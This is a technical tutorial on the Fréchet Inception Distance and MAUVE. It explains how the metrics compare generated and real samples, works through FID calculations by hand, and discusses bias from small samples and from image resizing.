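# Fréchet Inception Distance and MAUVE: measuring the realism and diversity of generated images and text

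## What it means to compare generated samples with real ones

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and MAUVE are scores for judging models that generate images or text. Each compares a batch of generated samples with a batch of real ones and returns a single number for the gap between them, so a single picture or paragraph has neither score. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID for images in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Lower FID is better, and zero is a perfect match. FID is still a standard tool, according to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026). Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed MAUVE for text in *MAUVE*. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

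### Distributions known only through samples

Here, a generator is a model together with its sampling settings. Each run uses fresh random numbers, so it usually returns a different image or text. Some outputs turn up more often than others, so the generator defines a probability distribution over everything it could produce. The real images or texts (the reference set) are also samples from a distribution, such as the distribution of all the news articles people might write. A perfect generator would have the same distribution as the real source.

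Nobody can write down the distribution of real data, and often the generator's distribution can't be written down either. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. There is no practical way to calculate how probable any given generated image was. Language models, by contrast, give an explicit probability for each next token (a word or piece of a word). But the generated text also depends on the decoding algorithm, the rule for picking tokens from those probabilities. Pillutla and colleagues therefore treat the model and decoding algorithm together as one distribution.

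When a model provides probabilities, the obvious way to evaluate it is by likelihood, which is how probable it makes real samples held back from training. This doesn't work for GANs, because they don't provide probabilities. It can also fail for text, because many decoding algorithms discard improbable tokens, and a human text containing even one discarded token gets a probability of zero.

A model can also have high likelihood and produce terrible samples. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows this with a mixture that uses a very good image model 1% of the time and outputs white noise the other 99%. The mixture still gives each real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gave it, so the log-likelihood falls by at most ln 100, about 4.61. That loss is tiny compared with the gap between two models, which can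 be in the thousands even for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces convincing pictures but has poor likelihood on new ones.

Likelihood also behaves oddly in diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), blurring real test photographs always raised their likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Likelihood is still the right measure for some tasks, such as compression, but to judge samples it is better to start by examining the samples themselves.

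### Realism and diversity

A generator can go wrong by producing things that no real source would produce, or by leaving out things that the real source does produce. Realism is how well each generated sample could pass for a real one, and diversity is how much of the variety in the reference set the generated samples cover. A generator can do very well on one and very badly on the other.

*VEEGAN* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a generator can score well on realism or coverage alone and still be bad. It used artificial data, for which the true clusters were known. In one test, the data came from eight small clusters of points arranged in a ring, and a generated point counted as good if it fell within three standard deviations of the nearest cluster's centre. An ordinary GAN produced 99.3% good points, but all of them were in one cluster. On a grid of 25 clusters, a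 variant called the unrolled GAN scattered its points so widely that it reached 23.6 clusters on average, but only 16% of its points were good.

The GAN on the ring suffered mode collapse, meaning that it produced only a few kinds of sample and left out the rest. A mode is a peak in a distribution, here one cluster. Srivastava and colleagues also used images made by stacking three handwritten digits as colour channels, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. A standard GAN design of the time produced 99 of them. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) attributes collapse to the discriminator processing each image separately. Nothing in the training signal then pushes the outputs apart, and they all drift towards whatever the discriminator currently rates as most realistic. In *PacGAN* (2017), a GAN whose discriminator receives two samples together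 recovered all 1,000 combinations.

That solved the problem for digits but not in general. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) report in *It's Never Too Late* that current text-to-image models return strikingly similar pictures when given the same prompt several times. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) use human judges to test for this in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, for instance by requesting an apple and checking how much the colour varies.

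The classic failure in generated text is repetition under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had the language model GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of passages were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of human ones. Each repetition made the next one more probable, so loops tended to continue once they started.

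The same experiment shows why picking probable words is the wrong aim. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38 and greedy text 1.50. Text sampled freely from the model's probabilities was less predictable than human text, with a perplexity of 22.73. Those passages rarely looped, but many were incoherent.

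Looping is mainly a failure of realism, since people do not write that way. Greedy decoding also reduces diversity, because it gives the same continuation every time for a given opening. Newer models can still loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), the small reasoning model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses to competition mathematics problems.

Sampling settings often trade one aim against the other. The main example for images is the guidance scale, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the diffusion model makes one prediction using the label and one without it, and the sampler combines them:

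guided prediction = with label + w × (with label − without label)

In Ho and Salimans, w = 0 means no guidance. Raising w makes each picture fit its label better but also makes the pictures more alike. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) instead uses a scale equal to w + 1, so a scale of 1 means no guidance.

### Embeddings, averages and histograms

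Comparing two sets of images pixel by pixel does not work well. Theis and colleagues took crops from 50,000 small photographs, shifted the crop window by a pixel or more, and searched for the original closest in pixel distance. A shift of two pixels hardly changes how a picture looks, but it was enough to make the search return the wrong photograph.

The usual remedy is to compare embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a trained network assigns to an image or text, also called its features. Suppose a network assigns two numbers to each image. A photograph of a dog gets (0.90, 0.10), the same photograph shifted slightly gets (0.88, 0.12), and a truck gets (0.10, 0.80). The two dog pictures are 0.03 apart, and the first dog picture is 1.06 from the truck. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and what the network learned in training determines how useful the distances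 are.

A set of embeddings then needs a summary, and one choice is its mean and covariance matrix. For example, the four embeddings (0, 0), (2, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 4) have mean (2, 2). The covariance matrix measures how far each number spreads around its mean and how the numbers vary together. Averaged over the four points, the variance is 2 for the first number and 2.5 for the second. The covariance between them is 2, which is positive because they tend to rise together. A collapsed generator that produced (2, 2) four times would have the same mean, but its lack of diversity would show in the covariance matrix, where every entry would be zero.

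Another choice is a histogram. We sort the embeddings into clusters, replace each one with its cluster number (this is quantisation), and count how many fall in each cluster. Suppose ten human texts fall into three clusters as 5, 3 and 2, and ten generated texts fall as 8, 1 and 1. As proportions, the human histogram P is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the generated histogram Q is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution accounts for another. For each cluster, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two proportions, weight it by the first distribution, and add up:

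KL(P|Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.23

Swapping P and Q gives KL(Q|P) ≈ 0.20. The order matters because KL(P|Q) grows when people write texts that the generator rarely produces, which is a loss of diversity, while KL(Q|P) grows when the generator often produces texts that people rarely write, which is a loss of realism.

Now suppose the generated texts fall as 8, 2 and 0. The last term of KL(P|Q) becomes 0.2 ln(0.2/0), making the sum infinite. KL(Q|P) stays finite, at about 0.29, because a cluster with no generated texts adds nothing to that sum. An infinite value is useless for ranking, since a generator that misses one rare kind of text gets the same result as one that misses nearly everything. With small samples, a cluster can also be empty by chance. MAUVE avoids the problem by comparing each histogram with blends of the two and using the results to form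 a divergence curve.

The choice of distance affects which of the two errors counts more. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data with several peaks. Minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model spread the distribution over all the peaks and over regions with no data, whereas minimising either of two other common distances fitted it to one peak and ignored the rest.

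### The Inception Score

Before FID, the usual automatic measure for images was the Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues proposed in 2016. It uses an Inception image classifier, trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, to give each generated image a probability for each of 1,000 classes. The classifier should assign nearly all the probability to one class when an image clearly shows one object, while the average over all images should be spread across many classes. The score takes the KL divergence from each image's class probabilities to that average, averages over the images, and exponentiates the result.

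In a two-class example, the classifier might be certain that half the images are dogs and half are trucks. Each image then has probabilities (1, 0) or (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), each image's divergence from that average is ln 2, and the score is 2. If the classifier is certain that every image is a dog, the average equals each image's own probabilities and the score is 1. The score is also 1 if every image is a blur to which the classifier assigns (0.5, 0.5). With 1,000 classes, the maximum score is 1,000.

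The Inception Score tracked human opinion to some degree. Annotators distinguished a GAN's images from real ones 78.7% of the time, but 71.4% of the time when the GAN's images were limited to the top 1% by Inception Score.

Heusel and colleagues point out a defect in the Inception Score: its calculation uses no real images. The score is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and the labels are spread evenly across the classes. A generator that only repeated one clear picture per class would therefore get the maximum score of 1,000. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) gives a one-dimensional example in which the real data come from two overlapping bell curves, centred at −1 and 1. Numbers drawn evenly from −100 to 100 score higher than the real data because almost all of them are easy to classify. Barratt and Sharma also adjusted a GAN's images to raise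 their score and reached 900.15, though the pictures looked no more natural.

The guidance scale shows what the missing reference set costs. Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures at each of many settings and computed both scores:

| Guidance w | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
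| 4 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

The Inception Score keeps rising as w increases, even though variety shrinks. Each picture has an assigned class, so the classes stay evenly spread even when all the dogs start to look the same. FID improves at first and then gets much worse. But it is nearly the same at w = 0 and w = 1, even though w = 0 gives more varied pictures and w = 1 gives clearer individual ones. Because a single number cannot capture this difference, other researchers developed precision and recall, which measure realism and diversity separately.

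### The recipe FID and MAUVE share

Both scores bring in real samples, and both follow the same four steps.

1. **Sample.** Draw a batch from the generator and assemble a reference set. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated images, and Pillutla and colleagues 5,000 generated texts per setting.
2. **Embed.** Run both sets through one fixed network. FID uses the 2,048 pooled features of the classifier Inception-v3, and MAUVE by default uses a language model, GPT-2 Large.
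3. **Summarise.** FID reduces each set to its mean and covariance. MAUVE clusters the two sets together and reduces each to a histogram.
4. **Compare.** FID applies a formula for the distance between two Gaussians, the bell-shaped distributions that a mean and covariance fully specify. MAUVE computes KL divergences between the histograms and their blends, and takes the area under the resulting curve.

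The two scores differ in the last two steps, and each discards most of the detail in its embeddings in the third step. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) points out that FID gives two sets with the same mean and covariance a distance of zero, however different they are otherwise. MAUVE treats two texts in the same cluster as identical.

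## Computing the Fréchet Inception Distance

FID can be computed by hand for one or two features, and these cases show which differences between image sets it detects and which it conflates.

### From images to means and covariances

The standard procedure follows Heusel and colleagues:

1. Generate 50,000 images.
2. Resize each one to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3.
3. Run each image through the network and keep the 2,048 numbers that come out of its last pooling layer.
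4. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the 50,000 embeddings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the reference set. Heusel and colleagues used every image in the training set.
6. Apply the formula.

The function used to resize images can change the FID. When an image is shrunk, each new pixel replaces several old ones. Antialiased functions average over all the old pixels, whereas aliased functions skip some of them, which leaves jagged edges and false patterns. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) compared real images shrunk with an antialiased function to the same images shrunk with aliased ones, and found that the Inception features changed drastically. Aliasing can also make a generator seem better than it is, because aliased functions gave lower FIDs on several common datasets. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same generator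 because they used different image libraries.

In step 3, the last convolutional stage of Inception-v3 produces 2,048 small grids, each recording where in the picture some pattern appears. The pooling layer averages each grid, so the features show how strongly a pattern appears but not where. A single affine layer (a weighted sum plus a constant for each class) then turns these features into class scores, as Lee and Kim (2026) note in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*. The Inception Score uses the class probabilities, but Heusel and colleagues used the pooling layer instead to get a fuller description of each image.

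After step 4, the calculation needs only the mean and covariance of each image set. The mean consists of 2,048 numbers. The covariance matrix has 2,048 rows and columns, but it is symmetric, so it holds about 2.1 million distinct numbers. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, describe the usual practice of computing the reference statistics in advance from the training set and reusing them for every generator. ecosyste.ms' *Two time-scale update rule for training GANs*, a copy of the notes to Heusel and colleagues' code, lists ready-made statistics for several datasets. ImageNet has separate files for the training and validation images, so researchers should report which they used.

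### The formula

Let the reference embeddings have mean a and covariance matrix A, and the generated ones mean b and covariance matrix B. Then

FID = ‖a − b‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr(√(AB))

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the two means across the 2,048 features. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The diagonal of a covariance matrix holds the variances, so Tr(A) is the total variance of the reference embeddings and Tr(B) is that of the generated ones. The last term subtracts the spread that the two sets have in common. If A and B are equal, √(AB) is A, and the three covariance terms cancel.

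FID is a squared distance. Heusel and colleagues wrote d² on the left of their equation, and *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines FID as the squared distance. Papers report it without taking the square root. An FID of 16 therefore corresponds to a distance of 4 and an FID of 4 to a distance of 2, so a generator with four times the FID of another is twice as far from the reference set.

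Squaring also means that the FIDs between successive sets don't add up to the FID between the first and last. If three sets differ only in the mean of one feature, which is 0 in the first, 1 in the second and 2 in the third, the FID is 1 between each successive pair but 4 between the first and third.

The score also depends on the scale of the features. If a network's outputs were all ten times larger, every score would be a hundred times larger, so an FD on one network's features can't be compared with an FD on another's. The same formula works for any kind of data that has a suitable network. Lee and Kim list the Fréchet video distance, which uses features from the action-recognition network I3D; the Fréchet audio distance; and Protein FID, which uses embeddings from the protein model ESM3.

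### One feature

With a single feature, the covariance matrices shrink to two variances, σ² for the reference set and τ² for the generated one. The square root of their product is στ, and the covariance terms become σ² + τ² − 2στ, which is (σ − τ)². So

FID = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)²

Suppose that the reference set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Here are three generators that are wrong in different ways, with the KL divergence from the reference to the generated Gaussian for comparison:

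| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | FID | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Too narrow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Too wide | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

If the feature measured brightness, the first generator would make all its pictures a little too bright. The second would make only medium-bright pictures and so lack diversity. The third would lack realism because some of its pictures would be darker or brighter than real ones usually are. All three have an FID of 0.25, so you couldn't tell from the score which fault a generator had.

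The tie comes from the choice of distance. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives the KL divergence between two such Gaussians as

ln(τ/σ) + (σ² + (a − b)²)/(2τ²) − 1/2

By this measure the narrow generator is about six times as bad as either of the others, because it gives very little probability to the outer parts of the reference distribution. If it collapsed completely (τ = 0), the KL divergence would be infinite, but FID would rise only to 1, the same as for a generator with the right spread and a mean off by one standard deviation.

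When the features within each set are uncorrelated, FID is the sum of these one-feature scores. Small errors can then add up. A mean shift of 0.02 in each of 2,048 features gives an FID of 0.82, even though the shift is too small to notice in any one feature.

### Moving one Gaussian onto the other

The formula solves a transport problem. If we treat each Gaussian as a cloud of points, we can pair every reference point x with a generated point y, using up both clouds. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared distance between partners over all possible pairings. *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (Bhatia, Jain and Lim, 2017) derives the covariance part of this minimum from the properties of matrices.

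The means come out first. Whatever the pairing, the average of x − y is a − b, so every pairing has to pay ‖a − b‖². What is left is the cost of pairing the two clouds after centring both of them at zero. Expanding the square gives

average of ‖x − y‖² = Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr(M)

where M is the covariance between partners. Its diagonal shows, feature by feature, how strongly x and y rise and fall together. A and B don't depend on the pairing, so the cheapest pairing is the one that makes Tr(M) as large as possible.

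With one feature, M equals στ times the correlation between partners. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the largest M is στ, which gives the (σ − τ)² of the previous examples. With more features, A, B and M must together form a valid covariance matrix, meaning that no weighted sum of the features of x and y can have a negative variance. Bhatia and colleagues prove that the largest Tr(M) under this condition is Tr(√(AB)), which completes the formula.

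The derivation uses the covariances but does not assume that the distributions are Gaussian. It minimizes over all pairs of random vectors with covariances A and B, so FID is the lowest transport cost that any two distributions with these means and covariances could have. Two Gaussians reach that minimum. Inception features are not exactly Gaussian, so their true transport cost can be higher than FID.

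In the cheapest pairing, each reference point goes to one definite place:

T(x) = b + S(x − a), where S = A^(−1/2) R A^(−1/2)

Here A^(1/2) is the square root of A, A^(−1/2) is the inverse of that root, and R is the square root of the product A^(1/2) B A^(1/2).

For one feature, S is τ/σ. The map T subtracts the reference mean, rescales, and adds the generated mean, so a point two standard deviations above the reference mean moves to two standard deviations above the generated mean. For the narrow generator in the table, T maps x to x/2. Each point moves by half its value, so the average squared move is a quarter of the reference variance, or 0.25, as before.

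For S to turn the reference covariance into the generated one, it must satisfy SAS = B. It must also be symmetric with positive eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it doesn't rotate), because some maps produce the right cloud but move the points farther than necessary. For example, rotating a round cloud with two uncorrelated features of variance 1 by a quarter turn produces the same cloud, but moves the points by an average squared distance of 4 when they didn't need to move at all. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* shows that symmetry and positive eigenvalues rule this out because they make T the gradient of a convex function, and by Brenier's theorem such a map gives the smallest average squared distance. Lee and Kim use the same map to split an FID into contributions from different directions in feature space.

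### Two correlated features

FID can also detect a fault that doesn't show up in any single feature. Suppose one feature responds to sand and another to sea. In the reference photographs, both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because beaches usually have both. A generator produces sand and sea in the right amounts but independently, so their correlation is 0. Each feature's histogram would look the same for the generated images as for the photographs.

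The generated covariance matrix B is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so AB is just A. The square root of a matrix is a matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself, which is different from taking the root of each entry. For A, with rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), the root has rows (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). To check, 0.894² + 0.447² is 1, and 2 × 0.894 × 0.447 is 0.8. The trace of the root is about 1.789, and

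FID = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.789 ≈ 0.42

The transport map shows where the 0.42 comes from. Along the diagonal on which sand and sea increase together, the reference variance is 1.8 and the generated variance is 1, so the standard deviations are 1.342 and 1 and their squared difference is 0.12. Along the other diagonal, on which one increases as the other decreases, the reference variance is 0.2 and the generated variance is again 1, so the standard deviations are 0.447 and 1 and their squared difference is 0.31. Most of the score comes from pictures with a lot of sand and little sea, or the reverse, which the generator makes too often.

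Here A and B share their special directions, so we could work along each one separately. Usually they don't. The four reference embeddings of the previous section had variances 2 and 2.5 and a covariance of 2. Consider a generator with the same means and variances but no covariance. The product AB has rows (4, 5) and (4, 6.25), which isn't even symmetric. For two features there is a shortcut, since the trace of the root is the sum of the square roots of the two eigenvalues:

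Tr(√(AB)) = √(Tr(AB) + 2√det(AB))

The trace of AB is 10.25 and its determinant is 5, so the trace of the square root of AB is 3.84 and the FID is 9 − 7.67 = 1.33. For the collapsed generator from the previous section, B is zero and the FID equals the total variance of the reference set, 4.5.

### Calculating the matrix square root

A matrix can have many square roots, because each eigenvalue of the root can be positive or negative. FID uses the root whose eigenvalues are all positive. Bhatia and colleagues note that when A and B have full rank, the eigenvalues of AB are positive and exactly one such root exists. Some papers, including *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, write the last term with the symmetric product A^(1/2) B A^(1/2) instead of AB. The two products have the same eigenvalues, so the score is the same.

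The original code finds the square root of AB with a routine from the Python library SciPy, as Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) describe in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*. The routine rewrites AB as a rotation of a triangular matrix, computes the square root of the triangular matrix one entry at a time, and rotates the result back. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of features. On their workstation, computing the root for 2,048 features took about 10 seconds, as long as running 10,000 images through Inception-v3.

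The formula needs only the trace of the square root of AB, which can be computed from the eigenvalues of AB. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj used this to speed up the calculation for small batches. For 128 generated images, they computed the same trace from a 128 × 128 matrix, which cut the time for the full FID calculation from 12.15 to 0.23 seconds. The method saves no time for 50,000 images, because the substitute matrix would be larger than the original.

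In a test with a known answer of 14,283, rounding errors made the SciPy routine's result off by 175, more than 1%, in 32-bit precision. In 64-bit precision, its default, the error was negligible. Rounding can also turn an eigenvalue that should be zero into a tiny negative number, whose square root is imaginary. For example, the square root of −0.000001 is 0.001i. *HistoFID* (2026), which computes Fréchet distances for pathology images, uses 64-bit precision and requires the leftover imaginary part to stay below 0.001. Custom implementations should include a similar check, because code that drops a large imaginary part without warning will still return a plausible number.

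### Why 2,048 images are too few

A covariance matrix has full rank only if the embeddings spread in every direction. Two points in a plane, for example, lie on a line, so they have no spread perpendicular to it. In general, n embeddings can spread in at most n − 1 independent directions, so a full-rank covariance matrix for 2,048 features requires at least 2,049 images.

Suppose, for example, that the reference set has two uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, and a perfect generator happens to produce two images with features (0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0). Software usually divides by n − 1 when it computes a covariance, so the variance of the first feature is about 1. The variance of the second is 0, because two images are too few to show the generator's spread in that direction as well. The FID is therefore about 1, even though the generator is perfect.

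With too few images, the calculation may also fail. Heusel and colleagues warn in their notes, copied at ecosyste.ms, that the square root can then produce complex numbers or invalid results. They recommend using at least 10,000 images.

Using more than 2,049 images removes the zero directions but doesn't make the estimate good. The covariance matrix has 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate, and in many directions the estimated spread will still be far too small. Yang and colleagues say that far more than 2,048 images are needed, and Berthet and colleagues give 10,000 or 50,000 as the usual numbers. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* proves that, for Gaussian data, the number of images the standard calculation needs grows with the square of the number of features. Some upward bias remains even at 50,000 images.

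### Why Heusel and colleagues chose two moments and a Gaussian

Two distributions are the same if every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both. Polynomials are such a family, and their averages are the moments of a distribution. The first moments are the means, the second moments give the variances and covariances, and higher moments describe features such as lopsidedness. Heusel and colleagues started from this fact and took polynomials of the Inception features instead of the pixels to make the comparison relevant to vision.

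"GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash ..." uses only the first two moments, the mean and covariance, "for practical reasons". Adding the third would be impractical, since 2,048 features have about 1.4 billion distinct third moments. The paper then assumes a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the least structure beyond those two. That makes the Gaussian a sensible default when nothing else is known, but it doesn't show that Inception features follow one.

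The Gaussian approximation also reduces the computation. One could instead match the generated embeddings directly to the real ones by finding the pairing with the smallest total distance. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* describes an exact method whose running time grows with the cube of the number of points. For 50,000 images, that cube is about 15,000 times larger than the cube of 2,048, the embedding dimension, which determines the running time of the matrix square root.

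### The test on disturbed faces

To check that the score responds to damage, Heusel and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. They computed the reference statistics from all the images, then took 50,000 at random and disturbed them in six ways:

| Disturbance | Levels |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise blended into the image | 0, 25, 50 and 75% noise |
| Gaussian blur | standard deviation of 0, 1, 2 and 4 |
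| Five black rectangles at random places | 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 of the image size |
| Swirl around the centre | strength of 0, 1, 2 and 4 |
| Salt and pepper noise (pixels turned black or white) | 0, 10, 20 and 30% of pixels |
| Faces replaced by ImageNet pictures | 0, 25, 50 and 75% of images |

FID rose at every step for all six disturbances. Heusel and colleagues subtracted the Inception Score from its maximum so that it should also rise as the disturbance increased. Instead, it fluctuated or stayed flat for some disturbances, and in the worst case it fell. Mixing ImageNet pictures in with the faces predictably misleads the Inception Score, because they add many confidently recognised classes. FID rises when the same pictures are added, because it compares the images with a reference set of faces.

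The test showed that FID was the better of the two scores at detecting gross damage. The disturbance increased in large steps, and little of a face remains in an image that is three-quarters noise. None of the disturbances reduced only diversity, for example by repeating a few undamaged faces, so the experiment did not test for mode collapse. Heusel and colleagues described the result as consistent with human judgement, but they compared FID with the disturbance level, not with human ratings.

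Berthet and colleagues later tested much finer steps on small ImageNet pictures, using blurs with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1, squares of 5 to 20% opacity, and mixtures with 1 to 10% of CelebA faces. They drew fresh samples 512 times and counted how often each score put the levels in the wrong order. With 5,000 or more images, FID made more mistakes than MIND on all three disturbances. MIND is their proposed replacement for FID, and it averages transport costs along many single directions.

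Heusel and colleagues introduced FID in a paper that was mainly about training GANs with separate learning rates for the generator and the discriminator. They used the score to decide when to stop training and which method performed better. On CelebA, separate rates lowered the best FID of a standard GAN from 21.4 to 12.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, the score fell only from 37.7 to 36.9, and such a small difference is much harder to interpret.

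## Deciding whether a difference in FID is real

If one GAN has an FID of 36.9 and another has 37.7, the lower score may come from a better recipe, but models built with the same recipe can also differ in FID. Researchers have measured how much the score changes with the number of images, the resizing function, the evaluation software and the random seeds.

### Small samples raise the score

The mean estimated from a finite number of images differs from the generator's true mean by a random error. Because FID squares the distance between means, these errors don't cancel out. On average they add Tr(B)/N to the score, where N is the number of generated images and Tr(B) is the total variance of their features. Errors in the estimated covariance matrix raise the score further, because on average the estimated matrix shares less spread with the reference matrix than the true one does.

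The size of this bias depends on the generator. For Gaussian features and exact reference statistics, it is roughly (τ² + στ/2)/N, where σ and τ are the reference and generated standard deviations. The three one-feature generators discussed earlier, one shifted, one too narrow and one too wide, all had an FID of 0.25. If each produces only ten images, the average scores are about 0.40 for the shifted generator, 0.30 for the narrow one and 0.56 for the wide one, so the generator with too little diversity scores best.

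Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derive that a smooth function of averages estimated from N samples has an expected error of about K/N. K depends on how curved the function is and how much the samples vary, so it differs between generators. They plotted FID against 1/N for four kinds of GAN and got straight lines with very different slopes. Even two GANs with the same architecture, trained separately, swapped ranks as N changed. Using the same N for both models therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

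The real-to-real baseline, the score for one set of real images against another, shows how large the bias can be. Ideally it would be zero. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, gives these values for CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Images in each set | Real-to-real FID | FID × images |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 121.0 | 24,200 |
| 512 | 76.0 | 38,900 |
| 2,000 | 24.3 | 48,600 |
| 2,500 | 19.5 | 48,800 |
| 25,000 | 1.99 | 49,800 |

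For sets of 2,000 or more images, the product in the last column is nearly constant, as the K/N rule predicts. The rule fails for the smallest sets, which have far fewer images than features. If it also holds for sets larger than those in the table, two sets of 50,000 real images would have an FID of about 1.0. A generator could be perfect and still score 1.99 when 25,000 of its images are compared with 25,000 reference images.

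The baseline also varies with the dataset, so a baseline from one dataset can't be used for another. At 2,500 images per set, Chen found a baseline of 19.5 for CIFAR-10 but 25.9 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

With small samples, FID can also improve when real features lose diversity. Chen took two sets of 2,500 real embeddings and pulled one set 10% of the way towards its mean. The FID fell from 19.50 to 19.43, averaged over eight repetitions. Shrinking the set made it match the reference distribution slightly less well, but this added less to the FID than the reduction in bias removed.

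### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

Since the bias is close to K/N, a straight line through FIDs at several sample sizes can remove most of it. Chong and Forsyth proceed as follows:

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their embeddings once.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes at regular intervals from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. For each size, shuffle the embeddings, take that many and compute the FID.
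4. Fit a straight line to the 15 scores, with 1/N on the horizontal axis.
5. Read off the line's value at 1/N = 0.

Two sample sizes are enough to illustrate the extrapolation. Suppose model A scores 12.0 with 10,000 images and 10.4 with 50,000, while model B scores 11.8 and 10.6. Between these sizes, 1/N falls from 0.0001 to 0.00002. A's slope is 1.6/0.00008 = 20,000, so its remaining bias at 50,000 images is 20,000/50,000 = 0.4 and its extrapolated FID is 10.0. B's slope is 15,000, so its remaining bias is 0.3 and its extrapolated FID is 10.3, which makes A the better model by FID even though B scores lower with 10,000 images.

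Chong and Forsyth checked the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000 images, then comparing the prediction with the measured score. The predictions were accurate for all their models. Nobody can directly measure the FID for infinitely many images, but repeated estimates of it agreed closely.

They also replaced the generator's random input noise with a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills the space more evenly than random draws. This reduced the standard deviation of the FID of BigGAN, an ImageNet model, from 0.056 to 0.042 over 50 repetitions with 50,000 images.

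Chong and Forsyth advise against ever comparing generators by FID at a finite N. That seems too strict for a gap of ten points at 50,000 images, where the bias is probably much smaller. Their warning is justified for scores near 2, because the bias can make up a large part of the score. Extrapolating FID to infinite N takes little extra compute, since it reuses images the researcher has already generated. However, it treats the reference statistics as exact, so it removes only the bias from the generated side. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is another option, which compares the same features and has an unbiased estimate.

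### Resizing and compression

Resizing functions that skip pixels change the Inception features, and *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* measures how this affects FID. The tests used FFHQ, a collection of face photographs 1,024 pixels wide, and StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on them. Every image had to be shrunk to 299 pixels for Inception-v3. In the table, PIL, TensorFlow and PyTorch are software libraries, and only PIL's functions average over all the original pixels.

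| Resizing function | Real photographs against the same photographs resized by PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2 against photographs resized by PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2 and photographs both resized by this function |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

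The FID between the photographs resized with PyTorch and the same photographs resized with a different function is 4.36. That is larger than the FID of 2.98 between StyleGAN2's images and the photographs when both are resized with PIL bicubic. The middle column of StyleGAN2 scores shows what happens when a researcher downloads someone else's reference statistics and resizes the generated images with a different library, which is an easy mistake to make. The mismatch raises the FID from 2.98 to 7.45. The differences are much smaller when the resizing functions match, but the crudest function gives the lowest score because it discards detail from both sets, so the generator isn't penalized for getting that detail wrong.

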